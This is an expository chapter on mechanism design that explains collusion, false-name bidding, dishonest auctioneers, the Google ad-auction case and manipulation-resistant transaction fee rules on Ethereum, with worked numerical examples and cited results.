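A dominant strategy is a player's best choice whatever the others do separately. But players can also make deals with each other or bid under several names, and the coordinator can break its own rules.

### Bidders who work together

In the earlier VCG auction of two items, player 1 offers 10 for the pair, and players 2 and 3 value one item each at 8 and 7. If players 2 and 3 bid honestly, they win and pay 3 and 2. If both bid 10 instead, each pays 10 − 10 = 0, because each player's higher bid lowers the other's payment.

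This deal holds without any enforcement. If player 3 bids 10, player 2 pays nothing whether it bids 10 or 8, so it has no reason to break its promise. Only the seller loses, because the items still go to the players who value them most. But if players 2 and 3 valued their items at only 3 each, they would still win the pair from player 1 with the same bids, and welfare would fall from 10 to 6.

### One bidder under several names

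A player can also do this alone. Suppose player 1 has only one competitor, which values the pair at 6. If the competitor bid for the pair under its own name, it would have to pay 10 to win. Instead it opens two accounts and uses each to bid 10 for a different item. Both accounts win and pay nothing, so the competitor gains 6, and welfare again falls from 10 to 6.

*Combinatorial Auctions with Decreasing Marginal Utilities* credits this discovery to Sakurai and colleagues in 1999. Makoto Yokoo, Yuko Sakurai and Shigeo Matsubara then studied such false-name bids as a new kind of fraud in internet auctions, where a bidder may need only another email address to create a new identity. They proved that no rule for selling several items can both resist false-name bids and always achieve the highest welfare.

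The two-item auction shows why. If a rule is efficient, makes honesty a dominant strategy and charges losers nothing, it must use VCG payments. A single bidder then pays 10 to take the pair from player 1. Two names that bid b and c for the separate items pay

(10 − c) + (10 − b) = 20 − (b + c).

They win only if b + c is above 10, so together they always pay less than 10.

A coordinator can resist false names by selling the pair only as a unit in a second-price auction, because an extra bid then can't lower the price. Player 1 would win, and welfare would be 10 instead of 15. With m items, this rule guarantees only 1/m of the greatest possible welfare. According to *VCG Under False-name Attacks* (2019), under reasonable conditions no rule that resists false names can guarantee more than 2/(m + 1), which is two-thirds for two items and a fifth for nine.

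VCG is safe from false-name bids if the items are gross substitutes for every bidder. For example, if player 1 valued each item at 5 on its own, the two false names would pay 10 in total for a pair worth 6. *Optimal Mechanism Design for Agents with DSL Strategies* (2022) points out that a weaker condition, that extra items are worth less to a bidder who already has more, is not enough.

False names do more damage if winners can back out. *False-name-proofness with Bid Withdrawal* (2012) studies bidders who bid under several names and cancel some of those bids once they know the result. Suppose player 2, who wants only the first item, also bids 10 for the second under a false name. The false bid beats player 3, and player 2's payment for the first item falls from 3 to 0. Player 2 then cancels the false bid and keeps the first item for nothing, and the second item goes unsold.

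Refunds can also give players a reason to use false names. In the telescope auction with Bailey's refunds, group C loses but receives 7/3, or about 2.33. If C also enters a made-up group that bids 0, C and the made-up group each receive 7/4, or 3.50 in total.

A fixed price resists both deals and false names because no bid can change it. If each item costs 6, players 2 and 3 buy, and player 1 would not pay 12 for the pair. But the coordinator has to choose the price without using the bids. If it chooses 4, all three players want to buy, and the coordinator needs another way to decide who gets the items. If it chooses 6 and players 2 and 3 value the items at only 3, nobody buys.

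### Who guards the guardians?

Leonid Hurwicz's Nobel lecture, *But Who Will Guard the Guardians?* (2007), distinguishes the game a mechanism defines, which contains only legal strategies, from the "true" game, which also includes illegal ones. In a Nash equilibrium of the first game, no player gains by switching to another legal strategy, but a player may still gain by cheating. Somebody therefore has to enforce the rules, and that person may cheat too.

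In the prisoner's dilemma, for example, a fine of 3 makes cooperation each player's best choice. But a player who defects against a cooperator gains 2, so it could pay the inspector 1 to ignore the defection, and both would be better off. A second inspector could watch the first, but it could also take bribes, as could every inspector added after it.

Hurwicz thought the problem was serious but often solvable. Some people refuse to cheat, and if they have enough power or respect, they can discipline others. He called them "intervenors". Voters can remove officials who tolerate corruption, so the citizens whom the first guards protect can also be the final guards. Officials' ambition can also help. In one of his examples, members of an agency took bribes and passed a share up to their supervisors, until higher officials who wanted to advance their careers set up a sting.

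The chain of guards can also form a loop. Hurwicz imagines three guards, where the first protects the treasure and watches the third, the second watches the first, and the third watches the second. This works only if the watching is effective and the guards don't collude.

### Auctions that a seller has no reason to rig

Some rules give the coordinator itself a reason to be honest. Akbarpour and Li (2020), in *Credible Auctions*, study a seller who talks to each bidder privately. The seller can break the rules as long as everything each bidder sees has an innocent explanation. An auction is credible if the seller can't gain by cheating in this way.

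A sealed second-price auction is not credible. If the highest bid is $100 and the next is $70, the seller can charge the winner $99 and claim that someone else bid $99, and the winner can't tell. One auctioneer in Connecticut admitted to charging a trusting customer his full bid on every lot. A sealed first-price auction is credible, because the winner knows the price should be its own bid.

A rising-price auction is also credible, even if the seller can invent bids. Suppose two bidders have values spread evenly between 0 and 1, and one quits at 0.6. The seller can stop there and collect 0.60. If it uses a fake bid to push the price to 0.7, the remaining bidder has a 75% chance of staying, so the seller collects 0.525 on average. In the sealed auction, the seller already knows how high the winner would go, so it can add a fake bid without risking the sale.

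Akbarpour and Li prove that an auction can have any two of the following properties but not all three:

| Auction | One round of sealed bids | Honesty is a dominant strategy | Credible |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-price | Yes | No | Yes |
| Second-price | Yes | Yes | No |
| Rising-price | No | Yes | Yes |

The result covers auctions that maximise revenue and charge only the winner, when bidders' values are independent and come from the same well-behaved distribution. It also limits where the revelation principle applies, because that principle assumes an honest coordinator. A dishonest coordinator that asks every player for its type gets all the information it needs to cheat.

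Even the first-price auction can fail if the seller has private information. In *Dynamic Threats to Credible Auctions*, Banchio, Skrzypacz and Yang (2025) consider a seller whose cost is either 0 or 0.7 and two bidders who each value the item at 1 or 2 with equal probability. In the best auction, a seller with a cost of 0 sets a minimum price of 1, and bidders with a value of 2 bid 5/3. A seller with a cost of 0.7 sets a minimum price of 2.

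Suppose the seller's cost is 0 and the first bidder offers 5/3. The seller can tell the second bidder that the minimum is 2. Half the time the second bidder pays 2, and otherwise the seller falls back on the first offer, for an average of 1.83 instead of 1.67. Bidders who expect this will bid less from the start. Publicly announcing the minimum price prevents this, as does a rising-price auction.

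Another way around the trilemma is to use cryptography. In Ferreira and Weinberg's *Credible, Truthful, and Two-Round (Optimal) Auctions via Cryptographic Commitments* (2020), each bidder first sends a commitment, a coded version of its bid that nobody else can read and the bidder can't change later. Bidders reveal their bids only after all commitments are in, so the seller can't invent a bid of $99 in response to a bid of $100.

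The simplest version fails because the seller can enter fake commitments and reveal only the useful ones. Suppose there is one buyer, whose value is 1 or 2 with equal probability, and the minimum price is 1. An honest seller collects 1. A dishonest seller enters a fake bid of 2 and reveals it only if the buyer bid 2. The buyer wins ties, so the seller collects 2 if the buyer bid 2 and 1 otherwise, for an average of 1.50.

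The remedy is a deposit on each bid, which goes to the winner if that bid stays hidden. With a deposit of 1, the dishonest seller collects 2 half the time and nothing the other half, so cheating is no longer profitable. Ferreira and Weinberg's auction is truthful and credible, takes two rounds, and maximises revenue when the hazard rate of bidders' values never falls.

### Google's ad auctions

Online ad auctions give the coordinator many opportunities to influence prices. Search engines usually rank ads by the bid multiplied by the chance of a click, which they estimate themselves. Suppose one advertiser bids $10 a click with an estimated click rate of 10%, and another bids $6 with a rate of 5%. Their scores are 1.00 and 0.30. The first advertiser could match the second's score with a bid of $3, so it pays $3 a click.

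If the search engine raises its estimate for the second ad to 8%, that ad's score becomes 0.48 and the first advertiser pays $4.80, though nobody changed a bid. People in the industry call this squashing. The first advertiser sees only a higher price, which could also result from a stronger rival.

In *United States v. Google*, the government argued that Google used such "pricing knobs" to raise prices, while Google denied that they proved monopoly power. In August 2024 a federal court held that Google had illegally monopolised the markets for general search and for search text ads through exclusive contracts, according to the Congressional Research Service's *District Court Holds That Google Unlawfully Monopolizes Online Search* (2024). The court found that Google "has profitably raised prices substantially above the competitive level", as quoted in the Department of Justice's *United States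 & Co-Plaintiff States v. Google LLC*.

The court also found that advertisers received less information about the searches that triggered their ads and could no longer opt out of having their keywords matched to other searches. Both changes make it harder for advertisers to control and check what they pay for.

The Google case shows that a coordinator can change its auction in its own favour when players have few alternatives. Because the case was about monopoly power, it doesn't show that Google invented bids or broke a promise to advertisers. In September 2025 the court ordered Google to publicly disclose material changes to its ad auctions.

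### Ethereum's transaction fees

Ethereum is a blockchain, a public record of transactions that many computers maintain without a central operator. Every 12 seconds, one participant, the block producer, adds a block of transactions to the record. Space in each block is limited, so users bid for it. The producer runs the auction, but it can ignore bids and add fake transactions of its own. Users can create new accounts for free and can pay the producer privately.

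A second-price auction would work badly here because the block producer can add fake bids. In an example from *Transaction Fee Mechanism Design* (Roughgarden, 2021), a block has room for three transactions, the top bids are 10, 8 and 3, and everyone in the block pays the lowest bid included. An honest producer earns 3 × 3 = 9. If it replaces the third transaction with a fake one that bids 8, it earns 2 × 8 = 16 from the two real users.

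Ethereum originally charged users their own bids, which gave them a reason to bid less than a transaction was worth to them. In August 2021 it switched to a design called EIP-1559. Each transaction must now pay a base fee, which the protocol calculates from earlier blocks. Blocks can hold twice as much as the protocol aims for on average. A full block raises the next base fee by 12.5% and an empty one lowers it by 12.5%, so six full blocks in a row, which take about 72 seconds, double it. The protocol destroys, or "burns", the base fee. Users can add a tip, which goes to the block producer.

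When a block has room for everyone willing to pay the base fee, the fee works as a posted price. Roughgarden proves that a user then does best by stating the most it would pay and offering a tip just large enough to cover the producer's small cost of including the transaction, as long as no other user bids above its own value. Users can't do better by colluding or by splitting their demand among several accounts.

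The fixed price and the burning depend on each other. Suppose the base fee is 10 and the producer keeps it. A user whose transaction is worth 7 can pay 10 publicly and get 4 back privately, so the base fee no longer excludes transactions worth less than 10. When the protocol burns the 10, the producer can't afford this refund.

Burning without a fixed price fails as well. If users paid their own bids and the protocol burned the money, a user with a value of 10 could bid 0 and pay the producer 5 privately, as in an example from *Transaction Fee Mining and Mechanism Design* (2023). Burning money here keeps the coordinator honest, rather than the traders as in the bilateral trades described earlier.

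Roughgarden compares several rules by whether the producer has a reason to follow them, whether users have a dominant strategy, and whether the producer and users can gain from a private deal:

| Rule | Producer follows it | Users have a dominant strategy | Resists private deals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users pay their bids | Yes | No | Yes |
| Users pay the lowest included bid | No | Almost | Almost |
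| Users pay their bids, and the protocol burns some of the money | Yes | No | No |
| EIP-1559 | Yes | Unless the base fee is too low | Yes |
| EIP-1559, but the producer keeps part of the base fee | Yes | Unless the base fee is too low | No |
| EIP-1559 with a fixed tip | Yes | Yes | Unless the base fee is too low |

When demand jumps and too many users are willing to pay the base fee, they compete through tips, and EIP-1559 becomes an auction in which they pay their bids. Fixing the tip would stop this competition, but a user with an urgent transaction could then gain by paying the block producer privately. In early 2024, about 2.3% of Ethereum's blocks were full.

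### Why no fee rule has every property

*Collusion-Resilience in Transaction Fee Mechanism Design* (Chung, Roughgarden and Shi, 2024) proves that when transactions compete for limited block space, no rule, even a randomized one, can at once make truthful bidding a dominant strategy for users, give the block producer a reason to follow the rule, and resist private deals.

They first prove a simpler version, in which the producer and all users together must have nothing to gain by departing from honest play. Payments to the producer stay within this group, so its total gain is the value of the confirmed transactions minus the burned money. For rules without randomness, the argument has four steps:

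- The rule must confirm the highest bids, since otherwise two users could swap bids and raise the total.
- The amount burned can depend only on how many transactions the rule confirms. If some other set of bids burned less for the same number, the group would submit that set instead.
- If honesty is a dominant strategy and many users have high values, each winner pays the highest losing bid.
- The producer can invent a losing bid just below the lowest winning one. This raises every payment without changing the amount burned, so the producer keeps the difference.

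For example, if a block has room for two and the bids are 10, 8 and 3, each winner pays 3. The producer can add a fake bid of 7.90 so that each winner pays 7.90 instead. A rule that passes the first three steps therefore always gives the producer a reason to cheat.

These results consider one block at a time. *Base Fee Manipulation In Ethereum's EIP-1559 Transaction Fee Mechanism* (2023) notes that the proofs of honesty assume short-sighted producers. Over many blocks, producers could leave space empty to lower the base fee, so that users have more money for tips. Roughgarden points out that they would then face a prisoner's dilemma, since each producer earns more from its own block by filling it.

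### Results since 2025

*A Small Collusion is All You Need* (Gafni, 2025) proves that if a producer and some number of users, however large, can gain by colluding against a fee rule, then a producer and two users can also gain in some situation. The difficulty of organising a large cartel in 12 seconds therefore does not make such a rule safe. The proof needs only a mild assumption about how the rule breaks ties. It splits the large cartel's plan into steps in which one user changes its bid, and shows that at least one step benefits a small group.

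Cartel members still have to trust each other, because each has private information about its own value. *Incentive-Compatible Collusion-Resistance via Posted Prices* (2024) points out that a cartel needs a truthful mechanism of its own. For example, if the members agree that the winner will pay the second-highest bid, the producer can cheat its partners by adding a fake bid.

Under EIP-1559, a producer can also exploit users without a cartel. *Characterizing Off-Chain Influence Proof Transaction Fee Mechanisms* (Ganesh, Thomas and Weinberg, 2025) describes a producer that refuses to include any transaction unless the user privately pays it an extra $5. The producer earns nothing from the burned base fee, so it gains if even one user pays.

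A second-price auction with encrypted bids discourages cheating by the producer, who must choose which bids to drop, which fake bids to add and what minimum price to set before anyone can read the bids. The producer also has no reason to run a private sale. However, the auction doesn't resist collusion between a producer and users who know each other's values, and Ganesh and colleagues had already proved that no rule can have all of these properties.

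Without encryption, the only deterministic rules that work are posted prices that burn a carefully chosen share of the payment. They need unlimited block space, and the protocol must know, without relying on the block producer, how users' values are distributed. Ganesh and colleagues also found randomized rules that work with limited space, but they call the one they built complex and probably impractical.

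Players can also hurt others at no cost to themselves. In a second-price auction, the second-highest bidder can raise its bid to make the winner pay more, while still losing the auction and paying nothing. In *Beyond Incentive Compatibility*, Zhang, Park and Wu (2026) look for rules under which nobody can harm an honest participant without losing something. They prove that if one producer controls a block of limited size, no rule can achieve all four of the following, though any three are possible together: users bid honestly, the producer follows the rule, the producer earns money from fees, and a producer working with a user can't harm honest participants without the pair losing something.

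The conclusion changes if at least three producers run the auction jointly with multi-party computation, a cryptographic method that lets them calculate a result together as if a trusted party had done it. If fewer than half of them cheat, the cheaters can add fake bids but can't drop real ones or change the outcome. Zhang, Park and Wu construct a rule for this setting that has all four properties. The rule has to use randomness, because any rule without it that keeps users honest and prevents them from harming others at no cost to themselves must confirm no transactions when there are more users than spaces. A producer and a user can still make a profitable deal under the rule, but their deal leaves honest participants no worse off.
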